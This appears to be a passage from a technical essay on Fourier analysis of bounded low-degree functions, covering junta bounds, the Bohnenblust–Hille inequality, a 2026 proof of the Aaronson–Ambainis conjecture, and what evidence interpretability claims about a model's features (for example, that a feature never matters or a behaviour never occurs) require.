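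The best approximation that uses only a given set J of variables is the average of f over all settings of the others. It keeps the terms whose groups lie inside J, so its mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients of all other terms, as *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture Is True For Random Restrictions* (2024) notes. An average of numbers between −1 and 1 also lies in that range, so the approximation stays bounded. (The theorems below mostly use the range −1 to 1. A probability p fits it as 2p − 1, which multiplies variances and mean squared errors by four.)

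Turning a score into a probability makes it bounded but can raise its degree. Suppose a model's score is x1 + x2 + x3, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts it into a probability. The result is approximately

0.5 + 0.171(x1 + x2 + x3) − 0.060·x1x2x3.

The score has no interactions, but the probability has a three-way interaction that accounts for 4 percent of its variance.

### Degree 1 by hand

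Let f = c0 + c1x1 + ... + cnxn, with outputs between −1 and 1. If we set each feature to match the sign of its coefficient, the output is c0 + Σ|cᵢ|, which is at most 1. Reversing every feature gives c0 − Σ|cᵢ|, which is at least −1. Together these imply

Σ|cᵢ| ≤ 1.

A few features are then enough for a good approximation. Suppose we keep the k largest coefficients, and the smallest of these has size t. The kept coefficients add up to at least kt, so the dropped ones add up to at most 1 − kt, and each has size at most t. The squares of the dropped coefficients therefore add up to at most t(1 − kt), which is never more than 1/(4k). For a mean squared error of 0.01, 25 features are enough, whether the function depends on 50 features or 34 million. The average of 50 features needs all 25, because each of the 25 dropped coefficients adds 1/2,500 to the error.

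At least one feature must also have a fairly large influence. The influence of feature i is cᵢ², and the variance is Σcᵢ², which is at most the largest |cᵢ| times Σ|cᵢ|. Since Σ|cᵢ| is at most 1, the largest |cᵢ| is at least the variance, and the largest influence is at least the variance squared. The average of n features attains this bound, since its variance is 1/n and each influence is 1/n².

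Extending these results to higher degrees takes new ideas, because the setting that makes every single-feature term positive may make the larger products negative, and the positive and negative terms can then cancel.

### Bounded functions are close to juntas

In *On the Fourier tails of bounded functions over the discrete cube*, Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues (2006) proved that a function of degree d with outputs between −1 and 1 is within mean squared error ε of a function that depends on at most 2^(O(d))/ε² variables, where O(d) means at most a constant times d. This bound does not depend on the original function's total number of variables.

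The proof keeps every variable whose influence is at least ε²/(16·C^d), where C is a constant. Since the total influence is at most d, the proof keeps at most 16·d·C^d/ε² variables. If the error were still above ε, a substantial part of the variation would come from variables that each have very little influence. Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues show that such a function must exceed 2 in absolute value on some inputs, which contradicts its bounded range.

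For degree 1, this holds because a weighted sum of many independent features, none with much weight, is approximately normally distributed, so it sometimes takes values far from its mean. At higher degrees, products of two or more features might cancel the single-feature terms whenever those terms add up to a large number L.

To rule this out, we take an input where the single-feature terms add up to L and flip each feature independently with probability (1 − ρ)/2. On average, this multiplies a product of r features by ρ^r, so the average output is a polynomial in ρ of degree at most d, and its coefficient of ρ is L. A classical fact about Chebyshev polynomials implies that the absolute value of this polynomial is at least about L/(2d + 2) for at least one ρ in a certain short list. The larger products therefore cannot cancel L at every noise rate, and at least one output must be as large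 in absolute value as the average.

If the function has hardly any single-feature terms, we fix most of the variables at random. If most of the squared coefficients belong to groups of about m variables, we leave each variable free with probability 1/m. A group of that size then has a good chance of containing exactly one free variable, which makes its product a single-feature term of the remaining function.

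The proof does not give a value for C, but its steps require C to exceed (2e)², or about 29.6. At degree 2 and ε = 0.1, the limit is therefore more than 2.8 million variables.

Some exponential growth of junta size with the degree is unavoidable. The address function with ten address bits has degree 11, and each of its 1,024 data bits decides the output equally often. Each data bit we leave out adds at least 1/1,024 to the mean squared error, so keeping the error to at most 0.1 requires at least 922 of the data bits.

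The theorem also covers functions whose degree is only nearly low, but the squared coefficients on groups larger than k must sum to at most exp(−O(k² log k)/ε). Even if the hidden constant were 1, this limit would be about one in a trillion for k = 2 and ε = 0.1. The three-way term in the logistic example is far too large to meet it, and so are the remainders of roughly a percent that Ma and colleagues' pairwise fits typically left.

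For two-valued functions, Bourgain's theorem requires only a limit of order ε/√k on the squared coefficients above degree k. Bounded functions need a stricter limit because averaging can shrink the coefficients of interactions among many features. For example, suppose we average a majority vote among n features over random errors that flip each vote with probability ¼. The average is bounded and depends equally on every feature, but its squared coefficients above degree k shrink exponentially in k.

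Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues constructed a more extreme example by applying a Chebyshev polynomial to a scaled sum. Their example shows that the condition is close to the best possible, apart from the factor log k. O'Donnell and Zhao (2015) later removed that factor in *Polynomial bounds for decoupling, with applications*, but their version allows a larger junta, of size 2^(O(k²/ε)).

### A few coefficients are enough

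The Bohnenblust–Hille inequality directly limits the number of interactions among variables, which can be large even when the number of variables is limited.

By Parseval's identity, the squared coefficients of a function with outputs between −1 and 1 add up to at most 1. This allows a million coefficients of size 1/1,000, and in that case no short list would be a good approximation. The inequality uses a lower power than the square. For a function of degree d with this range,

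Σ|c(S)|^p ≤ B^p, where p = 2d/(d + 1),

and B depends on d but not on the number of features. The power p is 1 at degree 1, 4/3 at degree 2 and 3/2 at degree 3. Lower powers give small coefficients more weight. The squares of a million coefficients of size 1/1,000 add up to 1, but their 4/3 powers add up to 100.

To turn this into a list, we keep every coefficient larger than some threshold a. Each dropped coefficient satisfies c² ≤ a^(2−p)·|c|^p, so the mean squared error is at most a^(2−p)·B^p. This equals ε when

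a = ε^((d+1)/2)/B^d.

Each kept coefficient contributes more than a^p to a sum that is at most B^p, so the number kept is at most

(B/a)^p = B^(2d)·ε^(−d).

At degree 1, B is 1 and the bound is 1/ε terms, four times the best bound from the hand calculation. Since each term has at most d variables, the approximation depends on at most d·B^(2d)·ε^(−d) variables, a bound Zhang also gives. For small errors at degree 3 and above, the theorem by Dinur, Friedgut and others gives fewer variables, but the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality gives a shorter list of terms.

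The factor ε^(−d) can be a real cost. Consider a function of 128 features, x0 to x63 and y0 to y63, with all 4,096 products xᵢyⱼ. Let hᵢⱼ be −1 if the binary forms of i and j both have a 1 in an odd number of places, and +1 otherwise, and let

f = (1/512)·Σ hᵢⱼ·xᵢ·yⱼ.

For any setting of the y features, let sᵢ be the sum of hᵢⱼyⱼ over all j. The columns of signs are orthogonal, so the squares of the 64 numbers sᵢ add up to 64 × 64 = 4,096. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their absolute values add up to at most √(64 × 4,096) = 512, so f stays between −1 and 1. All 4,096 coefficients have size 1/512, and a mean squared error of 1/128 requires keeping 2,048 of them. Larger versions of this function need about 1/(8ε²) terms for error ε, so no limit of order 1/ε terms can hold at degree 2.

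### Progress on the constant in 2026

Bohnenblust and Hille proved their inequality in 1931 for a different kind of polynomial, to answer a question by Harald Bohr about infinite series. For on/off features, Defant, Mastyło and Pérez proved an upper bound on B of order exp(c·√(d log d)), which remained the best for several years.

In September, Ivanisvili (2026) proved in *Polynomial Growth of Bohnenblust-Hille Constants on the Hamming Cube* that B is at most a constant times d^27. The same month, Slote, Tseng and Volberg (2026) lowered the power to 2.943 in *An m^{2.943} Bohnenblust–Hille Bound on the Boolean Cube*. They mention another paper, published online on 27 August, that proves the same result with a slightly larger power. Ivanisvili's proof and theirs both adapt a method that Pellegrino and Teixeira developed for the original kind of polynomial.

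Ivanisvili divides the features at random into two halves. Most large groups split fairly evenly, so fixing the features in one half leaves a function in which those groups have become much smaller. Let M be the largest possible value of a suitably weighted sum of the coefficients. The argument shows that groups of 12 or more features contribute at most ¾M, and a separate estimate limits the contribution of smaller groups to a constant times d^22. Hence

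M ≤ K·d^22 + ¾M,

which gives M ≤ 4K·d^22. Removing the weights costs another factor of d^5, and this produces the power 27.

The number of terms in the list depends on B^(2d), so even a polynomial bound on B allows very long lists. The new proofs don't give the constant in front of d^2.943. If that constant were 1, B^(2d) would be about 3,500 at degree 2 and 270 million at degree 3, before multiplying by ε^(−d).

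One step in the paper by Slote and colleagues gives a much more practical limit, with no unknown constant for real-valued functions. If we multiply every feature by a number t between −1 and 1, the Fourier expansion becomes a polynomial in t of degree at most d that stays between −1 and 1. The slope of such a polynomial at t = 0 is at most d, and here the slope is the sum of the single-feature terms. Choosing the features to match the signs of their coefficients gives

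Σ|c({i})| ≤ d.

If a probability has degree 3 in the features, at most 300 features can have a single-feature coefficient of 0.01 or more on the −1 to 1 scale, even in a dictionary of 34 million. A feature below that threshold could still affect the probability through its pair and triple coefficients.

### Learning from few random examples

A short list of large coefficients also makes a function easier to learn. Ivanisvili reports that Eskenazis and Ivanisvili used the inequality to learn bounded low-degree functions from a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Each example is a uniformly random setting of the features, together with the function's output.

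We can estimate every coefficient from the same examples and set the small estimates to zero. For example, suppose a function has 33,554,432 features, degree 1 and outputs between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 67,300 random examples are enough to estimate all the coefficients simultaneously to within 0.025, with 95 percent confidence. We then keep only the estimates of size 0.05 or more.

- Each kept coefficient has a true size of at least 0.025, so there are at most 40 of them. Each adds at most 0.025² to the mean squared error, or 0.025 in total.
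- Each dropped coefficient has a true size of at most 0.075. Their absolute values add up to at most 1, so their squares add up to at most 0.075.

The total error is at most 0.1. Fitting an arbitrary degree-1 function exactly would take more than 33 million measurements. With 1,000 features, the same method needs about 34,000 examples, so having over 30,000 times as many features only doubles the number of examples needed. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 100 times as many examples.

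The method saves model runs rather than computation. At degree 2, it can use the same examples for every pair, but it still has to calculate an average for each of hundreds of trillions of pairs. A sparse Fourier transform avoids this calculation, but it has to choose the inputs instead of using random ones.

### Some variable must be influential

The junta theorem has to allow exponentially many variables because a function's value can depend on different variables for different inputs. A good approximation to the address function with ten address bits needs nearly all the data bits, but a decision tree computes the function by reading only eleven variables on each input. We can therefore ask whether reading a few well-chosen variables on each input is enough to approximate bounded functions in general.

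Aaronson and Ambainis showed that it would be enough if every bounded function of low degree had a variable with reasonably large influence. They conjectured that the largest influence is at least some fixed power of the ratio of variance to degree. The conjecture goes back to a lecture by Aaronson in 2008.

It was already known that every two-valued function of Fourier degree d has a variable with influence at least Var/d³. O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio proved in 2005 that some variable has influence at least the variance divided by the decision tree depth, and the depth is at most d³.

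For other bounded functions, the earlier limits shrank exponentially with the degree. O'Donnell and Zhao show where this loss occurs. They use two copies of the features, y and z, and replace a product such as x1x3x7 with

y1z3z7 + z1y3z7 + z1z3y7.

The new function is a sum of terms yᵢ·gᵢ(z), and its largest value is at most of order d² times that of the original. Each term contains only one y feature, so the degree-1 argument applies again. If the new function stays between −1 and 1, setting each yᵢ to the sign of gᵢ(z) shows that Σ|gᵢ(z)| ≤ 1 for every z.

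Influence depends on the average of gᵢ², but this result bounds the average of |gᵢ|. For a polynomial of degree d − 1, the root mean square can be up to e^(d−1) times the mean absolute value. The resulting bound on the largest influence is Var²/e^(2d−2), which is Var² at degree 1 and falls by a factor of e² (about 7.4) with each further degree.

In November 2026, Turturean (2026), in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, proved that a function of degree d ≥ 1 with outputs between −1 and 1 has a variable with influence at least

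0.0000795·Var^(5/2)/d^6.

An unreleased Anthropic model, running in a research system that Turturean built at the company Physical Superintelligence, found the proof. The first complete version took three days and had the weaker bound Var^8/(2^23·π^12·d^12). The model then improved the exponents, and Turturean's team checked the final theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language.

The power of the variance can't be less than 2, because the average of n features has variance 1/n and largest influence 1/n². The bound must also depend on the degree, since a majority vote among n features, for n odd, has variance 1 but each influence is at most 1/√n.

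### The proof through fractional certificates

An ordinary certificate, a set of variables whose current values fix the output, is too strict for real-valued functions. For example, fixing the average of n features exactly requires all n of them.

A fractional certificate gives each variable a weight instead. At an input x, the weights must satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ the sum of the weights of the variables on which x and y differ,

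for every other input y. The cost is the sum of all the weights. For the average of n features, a weight of 2/n on every feature is enough, so the cost is 2 for any n.

**Low degree gives small certificates.** If f has degree d and outputs between −1 and 1, every input has a fractional certificate of size at most π²d². Turturean credits this result to Agarwal and Ben-David, who proved it with half that constant. Its proof uses the fact that a bounded polynomial of low degree can't change too quickly. The simplified proof by Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, uses the degree only in this step.

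Thresholding f at a level t gives a two-valued function g, which is 1 when f is above t and 0 otherwise. If a change to the input x reverses g, it must change f by at least |f(x) − t|. Dividing the weights for f by |f(x) − t| therefore gives a fractional certificate for g. The total weight of this certificate is large when f(x) is close to t.

**Cheap certificates imply an influential variable.** For a two-valued function g with outputs 0 and 1, let cost(x) be the cost of the certificate at x. The central inequality is

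largest influence ≥ 4 × average of [g = 1]/cost × average of [g = 0]/cost,

where a bracket is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and influence is the probability that flipping the variable changes g. For the AND of two features, the certificate costs 2 when both are on and 1 at the other three inputs. The right side is 4 × ⅛ × ¾ = ⅜, and both features have influence ½. Because the inequality averages 1/cost, a few inputs with very expensive certificates do little harm.

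The inequality has to include certificates for both outputs, 0 and 1. Lovett and Zhang had proposed a similar plan, but it needed an inequality that used the certificates for only one output, and Turturean gives a counterexample to that inequality. The counterexample has 1,024 groups of ten features, and its output is 1 if every feature in at least one group is on. Ten features certify any output of 1, but no feature has influence above 1/512. Certifying an output of 0 takes at least 1,024 features.

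Proving the central inequality is the hardest part. For an input x with output 1 and an input y with output 0, we multiply the two certificates' weights on each variable where x and y differ, then sum the products. Blanc and colleagues call this sum the overlap. Two ordinary certificates always overlap by at least 1, since otherwise some input would agree with both and would have to have both outputs. Fractional certificates can overlap much less, and the proof must show that a smaller overlap forces more influence.

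The proof assigns to each such pair another input with output 1, usually close to y, within limits set by the certificates. The assignment comes from a permutation of the inputs with output 1. The proof shows that a suitable permutation exists by writing a determinant as a signed sum over all permutations. Many terms cancel, but the determinant is not zero, and at least one surviving term corresponds to a permutation with the required properties.

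Integrating over all thresholds t shows that flipping some variable produces a mean absolute change in f of at least Var^(3/2)/(6K²), where K is the largest certificate cost. Influence uses squared changes, so the proof first averages f over every variable whose influence is small compared with its mean absolute change, which keeps at least three-fifths of the variance. Some remaining variable must then have an influence of at least a constant times Var^(5/2)/(L·K²), where L is the sum of all the mean absolute changes. Since K is at most π²d² and L is at most 4d², the denominator grows at most as d^6.

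### Reading features one at a time

The theorem leads to a simple procedure for approximating the output on a given input. We read the most influential variable, fix it at its value in the input, and repeat with the function that remains. This function is still bounded and has degree at most d, so the theorem applies again. When its variance is small enough, we stop and predict its average output.

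The procedure usually stops because the total influence is at most d at the start, and reading a variable reduces the expected total by that variable's influence. If every variable we read has influence at least m, we read at most d/m variables in expectation.

For a function with outputs between 0 and 1, Turturean's calculation shows that

(2d)^8·ε^(−14)·δ^(−8)

readings are enough to predict the output to within ε on all but a share δ of inputs. This number is polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/δ and doesn't depend on the number of features.

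The original motivation was quantum computing. If a quantum algorithm consults its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a bounded polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary algorithm can therefore approximate that probability on most inputs by reading polynomially many input bits. When speed is measured by the number of bits read rather than total computing time, exponential quantum speedups for yes-or-no problems thus require specially structured inputs, such as the periodic sequences in Shor's factoring algorithm. Blanc and colleagues point out that the corresponding statement for search problems is false.

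A version of the theorem also holds for features that are on less than half the time. Turturean combines the proof with a result by Girish, Mittal, Nehoran and Raz to show that the conjecture holds when each feature is on independently with any fixed probability p strictly between 0 and 1. The constants may depend on p, so the result doesn't give a useful number for very rare features.

For a model, the formula's numbers are far too large even with ordinary features. At degree 2, with ε = δ = 0.1, it allows

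4^8 × 10^14 × 10^8 ≈ 6.6 × 10^26 readings.

Part of this comes from simplifying the theorem. Repeating the calculation with Var^(5/2)/d^6 and the stated constant lowers the limit to about 1.8 × 10^14. That is still more than five million times the number of features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, so reading every feature would stay within the limit. The calculation also assumes we know which variable to read next. A researcher who didn't know the function would need many more model runs to estimate the influences at each step.

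These limits may be far above what real-valued functions need. At degree 1, even the sharper calculation gives a limit of 1.4 × 10^12 readings, but the argument by hand shows that 63 features are enough for the same accuracy, and they can be the same 63 on every input.

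## What each kind of enumeration claim needs

Take a score that gives one point for each of 1,000 features that is on, and ten more points when features 1, 2 and 3 are all on. With zᵢ equal to 1 when feature i is on and 0 when it is off, the score is

f = z1 + z2 + ... + z1000 + 10·z1z2z3.

The function has degree 3 and 1,000 relevant variables. Its product expansion has the 1,001 terms shown, and its Fourier expansion has 1,005. The last product term equals 1.25(1 + x1)(1 + x2)(1 + x3), which adds a constant, three pairs and a triple to the 1,000 single-feature terms. Other weights give the same counts unless some contributions cancel.

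A researcher studying f could make any of the four enumeration claims: that certain features have no effect, that a search has covered every interaction up to some size, that a list reproduces the function, or that the score never reaches some level. These claims need different kinds of evidence, even for a function as simple as f.

### Showing that a feature plays no part

Suppose the model also has a deception feature, and the claim is that this feature plays no part in f. The claim is true exactly when every coefficient on a group containing that feature is zero. The other 1,000 features can interact in any way, so the claim would still hold if f were their parity, which has degree 1,000, or if f had 2^1000 nonzero coefficients. This kind of claim therefore requires the named features to be irrelevant, but it doesn't require a limit on degree or sparsity.

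We can prove that a feature is irrelevant by showing that no chain of connections leads from it to the network's output, or by listing the terms of f exactly and finding the feature in none of them. Random flips provide weaker evidence. They can show that a feature's influence is small, but concluding that it is zero also requires a two-valued output and a known limit on degree, sparsity or junta size.

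A decision based on a score is harder to check than the score itself. A feature that is irrelevant to the score is also irrelevant to the decision, but a feature can affect the score without ever affecting the decision. Suppose feature 1,000 were worth half a point, and the model acted when the score was at least 1,006. The other features always add up to a whole number, so the extra half point could never carry the score over the threshold, even though the feature would affect the score on every input.

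Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, proved that such questions are hard in general for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature and then apply a threshold. When each feature has a few possible values, deciding whether a given feature is irrelevant to the decision is coNP-complete. Two inputs that differ only in that feature and lead to different decisions are enough to disprove irrelevance, but no known method confirms it efficiently in every case.

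The difficulty lies in the arithmetic. A feature matters only if some combination of the others brings the total to just below the threshold, and searching for a combination of numbers with a given total is a classic hard problem. (If the weights are small whole numbers, we can solve it quickly by building a table of the totals that the other features can reach.)

Explaining a single decision is easy for the same models. To find the smallest set of features that guarantees the current output, Bassan and colleagues rank the features by how far each could move the total, then keep features in that order until the rest can't push the total across the threshold. A researcher could therefore explain every decision in a large sample and still be unable to confirm that a named feature never matters. Confirming that a feature is irrelevant is also easy when features vary continuously and contribute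 smoothly, because it only requires checking whether the feature's contribution is zero.

### What a search up to some size leaves open

If we measure f with each feature and each pair on, we get a weight of 1 for every feature and 0 for every pair. These 500,501 measurements would lead us to predict a score of 1,000 with every feature on, but the true score is 1,010. Adding the triples brings the total to 166,667,501 measurements and reveals the three-way term.

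The search is then complete only because f has degree 3. It would have missed any four-way term, so a claim of coverage needs a bound on the degree that doesn't come from the search itself.

A model's design can supply an upper limit on degree. PolySAE's decoder, for example, has degree 3 by construction. Adding functions never raises the degree above the highest among them, and multiplying two functions gives a degree no higher than the sum of theirs. If each layer of a network multiplied pairs of outputs from the layer before, ten layers could reach degree 1,024, so this kind of limit is useful only for shallow computations.

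Even a single ordinary neuron can have Fourier degree n, where n is the number of features it reads. Many networks use neurons that add up their inputs and replace a negative total with zero. If the total is z1 + ... + zn − (n − 1), the neuron outputs 1 when all n features are on and 0 otherwise, and this function has degree n.

Random inputs can support an average version of coverage. Total influence is the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by the number of features in its group. Squared coefficients on groups of more than k features are therefore multiplied by more than k, and O'Donnell uses this to show that they add up to at most the total influence divided by k. If a decision with outputs −1 and +1 has a total influence of 2, groups of more than 20 features account for at most a tenth of the sum of its squared coefficients. A researcher can estimate total influence by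 flipping features on random inputs.

This limits the average effect of the unsearched interactions, but not their effect on a particular input. For example, the AND of thirty features would pass any such test because its total influence is only about 0.00000006.

### Average and worst-case error of a list

Suppose a researcher lists only the constant and the 1,000 single-feature terms in the Fourier expansion of f. This leaves out three pair terms and one triple term, each with coefficient 1.25. The squares of these four coefficients add up to 6.25, and the variance of f is about 264.7, so the list has an R² of 0.976.

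Every parity is −1 or +1, so the omitted terms can change the output by at most the sum of their absolute values, which is 5 here. The error reaches 5 whenever features 1, 2 and 3 are all on. With all 1,000 features on, the list predicts 1,005 instead of 1,010.

R² depends on the sum of the squares of the omitted coefficients, while the worst-case error depends on the sum of their absolute values. If the squares of m omitted coefficients add up to ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of their absolute values by √(mε). For the list above, this bound is √(4 × 6.25) = 5.

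This is why a reconstruction claim needs sparsity. Suppose a list has an R² of 0.99 for a function with variance 1, so ε is 0.01. The error is at most 1 on every input if only 100 terms are missing, but it could be 100 if a million are missing. It reaches 100 when the missing terms are a million single features with coefficients of 0.0001 each and all of those features are on. On a random input, their total is typically about 0.1.

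Terms like these are plausible in a neural network, because features that share neurons interfere slightly with one another. An adversary can search for an input on which these small effects add up. We can't usefully bound this kind of error from an R² such as the 0.71 that SPEX reached on the longest film reviews unless we also know how many terms are missing.

If we know a limit on a function's sparsity, we can also test whether a list of its terms is exact. Haviv and Regev (2015) note in *The List-Decoding Size of Fourier-Sparse Boolean Functions* that two different functions with at most k nonzero coefficients each must differ on at least 1/(2k) of all inputs. For k = 1,005, that is one input in 2,010. If a list of at most 1,005 terms matches the function exactly on 6,020 random inputs, we can say with 95 percent confidence that it matches on every input.

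Haviv and Regev also prove that on the order of n·k·log k random examples are enough to identify a two-valued function with at most k nonzero Fourier coefficients. They knew of no fast algorithm for finding the function from those examples.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) also measured the gap between average and worst-case error for three published language-model circuits, using 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, they replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from each of 1,000 other prompts. They then compared the circuit's predictions with the full model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

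| Task | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the right person in a sentence | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Name the next parameter in a description of Python code | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Complete a year with a later one | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

On the naming task, many of the worst cases involved a romantic object such as a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit become important in those sentences. The test was harsher than the original ones because the replacement activity could come from a sentence about a different object and place. The circuit for the years task performed best, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

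Sampling can bound a percentile of the error, but no number of samples can bound the largest error without a further assumption about the function. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95 percent confidence.

A verifier can provide a worst-case limit for a small network. Hadad and colleagues selected circuits that matched an image-recognition model on sampled inputs, then checked whether they still matched throughout a small region around those inputs. Between 9.5 and 46.5 percent kept matching, depending on the dataset. When the search required a verified match at each step, every circuit passed, but the circuits had about one to three more components on average. For handwritten digits, this raised the search time from a third of a second to about ten minutes.

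### Finding the largest output of a listed function

A "never" claim needs a complete and exact list, and we must also find the function's largest output. If the function has degree 1, we can do this easily by turning on every feature with a positive weight and turning off the rest. If it has k relevant variables, we can evaluate all 2^k settings.

We combine both methods to find the largest output of the score f. Only features 1, 2 and 3 interact, so we try their eight settings, and for each one the rest of the score is a plain sum. The largest output is 1,010. This combination works whenever a few features account for all the interactions, however many other features contribute separately.

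In general, though, the problem is NP-hard once pairs of variables can interact, as *Particle algorithms for optimization on binary spaces* (2011) notes. The proof turns any maximum cut problem into a function of degree 2.

We give each point of the network a feature that is on if the point is on one side of the cut and off if it is on the other. In the version in *Five Starter Problems* (2024), a link between points i and j contributes

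zᵢ + zⱼ − 2zᵢzⱼ.

Each link contributes 1 when exactly one of its two features is on, and 0 otherwise. Summing over all links gives a degree-2 function that counts the links between features that are on and features that are off. Any method that could quickly maximize every degree-2 function would therefore quickly solve maximum cut, which is NP-hard.

Caprara, Furini and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness of some optimization problems over correlation polyhedra*, write the same problem with features coded as −1 and +1, where each link contributes ½(1 − xᵢxⱼ), multiplied by a weight if some links matter more than others. A triangle of three linked points then gives

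3/2 − ½(x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3).

Its maximum is 2, because two of the three points must be on the same side.

A network with 1,000 points and 3,000 links has only 3,001 Fourier terms, few enough for a person to read in an afternoon, but its largest output may still be very hard to find. One setting that puts the output above a threshold is enough to disprove the claim that it never goes above it. When such a claim is true, no comparably short proof is known in general.

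Some functions of degree 2 are easier to maximize. If every pair has a non-negative weight in the product expansion, so that features only reinforce one another, efficient algorithms find the maximum. The maximum cut function doesn't meet this condition, because every linked pair has a weight of −2. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and Butler and colleagues' solver needed very little time for the short lists from ProxySPEX.

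The output can't exceed the constant plus the sum of the absolute values of the other coefficients, which gives an upper limit without any search. For f, this limit is 501.25 + 508.75 = 1,010, which is the exact maximum. For the triangle, the limit is 3, which doesn't rule out a division that cuts all three links.

If the list is incomplete, we also have to add the worst-case error to its maximum. The list of single-feature terms has a maximum of 1,005 and a worst-case error of 5, so we can conclude that f never exceeds 1,010. A researcher who ignored the error would wrongly conclude that the score never reaches 1,006.

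### How rare a behaviour can be

When the output is two-valued, random testing can sometimes replace the search for a maximum. Let g be 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't, and suppose it occurs on at least one setting. Each of the three measures then gives a lower bound on δ, the probability that the behaviour occurs on a uniformly random setting.

Suppose g depends on k features and at least one setting produces the behaviour. Every setting that agrees with that one on the k features also produces the behaviour. These settings make up 2^(−k) of the total, so δ is at least 2^(−k).

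If g instead has degree d, then δ is at least 2^(−d), because a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d is nonzero on at least a 2^(−d) fraction of inputs. This follows from the induction in the proof of Nisan and Szegedy's theorem.

Finally, suppose g has s nonzero Fourier coefficients. Since g² = g, the average of g² is δ, and by Parseval's identity the squared coefficients add up to δ. Each coefficient is an average of g multiplied by −1 or +1, so its size is at most δ. Therefore δ ≤ sδ², and δ is at least 1/s. (Coding the outputs as −1 and +1 instead can change s by one.)

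An AND of any number of features meets all three limits exactly.

These limits determine how many random tests a "never" claim needs. If the degree is at most 3, a behaviour that occurs at all occurs on at least one-eighth of settings. The probability that 23 random tests all miss it is then at most (7/8)^23, or 4.6 percent.

| Known limit on degree or junta size | Equivalent limit on sparsity | Smallest possible share of settings | Tests for 95 percent confidence |
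|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 3.1 million |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 1 in 1,073,741,824 | about 3.2 billion |

The total number of features makes no difference. An AND of thirty features has degree 30, so 23 tests miss it. A researcher who relies on 23 tests must therefore already know that the degree is at most 3.

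The output must also be two-valued. The score f has degree 3, but it reaches 1,010 on only one of its 2^1000 settings. Haviv and Regev discuss a way to check this condition when the sparsity is known. If a function with at most k nonzero coefficients ever takes a value other than 0 or 1, it does so on at least 2/(k² + k + 2) of all inputs. For k = 100, about 15,000 random tests are enough. They also show by example that this minimum fraction has to shrink roughly as fast as 1/k². The sum of an AND of twenty features and an AND of twenty others has about two million nonzero coefficients, but it equals 2 on only one setting in about a trillion.

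Ordinary inputs to a model don't set its features uniformly at random. If each feature is on independently with probability p ≤ ½, the two halves of the inputs in that induction have probabilities p and 1 − p instead of ½ each. Each factor of ½ in the limit becomes p at worst, so the behaviour occurs with probability at least p^d. With p = 0.01 and d = 3, this lower bound is one in a million, and the number of tests rises from 23 to about three million.

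In *A Near-Optimal Polynomial Distance Lemma over Boolean Slices*, Amireddy, Behera and colleagues proved a similar result for inputs with exactly k of the n features on. When k is at most half of n and d is small enough compared with k, a degree-d polynomial that isn't zero on all of these inputs is nonzero on at least a fraction of roughly (k/n)^d of them. A single AND comes close to this minimum. With 300 of Claude 3 Sonnet's 33,554,432 features on and d = 3, the fraction is about 7 × 10^(−16), which would require about 4 × 10^15 tests.

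Neither result covers features that depend on one another in arbitrary ways. With such features, there may be no lower limit on how rarely a dangerous combination appears in text, whatever the degree.

A researcher can avoid this problem by setting the features directly. If the degree is at most 3 and none of 23 uniformly random settings produces the behaviour, the conclusion applies to all 2^n settings, including every one that text can produce. But if one of the settings does produce the behaviour, the researcher still doesn't know whether any real input would.

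To settle the narrower claim, we need a description of the combinations of features that text can produce, which is hard to obtain. We could start by recording how often each pair of features is on together. But even deciding whether any distribution of on/off settings could produce a given table of these frequencies is NP-hard, according to a proof cited by Caprara and colleagues.

### Turning the score into a decision

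Now suppose the model acts when f is at least 1,006. Then features 1, 2 and 3 must all be on, and at most four of the other 997 can be off. About 41 billion settings meet these conditions, or about 4 × 10^(−291) of all settings.

The limits on rarity also work in reverse. A decision this rare must have degree at least 965 and more than 10^290 nonzero Fourier coefficients. Its degree is in fact 1,000. By inclusion-exclusion, the weight of the AND of all the features is

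1 − 997 + C(997,2) − C(997,3) + C(997,4) = C(996,4),

which is not zero. A score of degree 3 with about a thousand terms has become a decision that is about as complicated as possible by every measure.

A behaviour with high degree can be rare, but it doesn't have to be. If the threshold is 506 instead of 1,006, the model acts on about 40 percent of settings, and six random tests have a 95 percent chance of finding the behaviour. The degree is still at least 999, because with feature 1 off, the decision depends on whether at least 506 of the other 999 features are on, and a similar alternating sum shows that the AND of those 999 features has a nonzero weight.

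With the threshold at 1,006, all 1,000 features affect the decision, but random flips would never show it, because flipping feature 500 changes the decision in only a fraction of about 8 × 10^(−291) of settings. Its role is easy to see from the score's list, because the other features can total exactly 1,005.

A search for interactions in the decision gives different results depending on where it starts. If it starts with every feature off, turning on any group of up to 995 features leaves the decision unchanged. If it starts with every feature on, turning off feature 1, 2 or 3 alone changes the decision, but the other 997 features seem irrelevant until we turn off five of them at once.

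Listing the score's terms is much better for reconstruction than listing the decision's terms. The score's 1,001 terms and the threshold describe the decision exactly, while the decision's own Fourier expansion has more than 10^290 terms. An approximate list of the score's terms would also work if its worst-case error were below half a point. True scores are whole numbers, so applying a cutoff of 1,005.5 to the predicted score would give the right decision on every setting.

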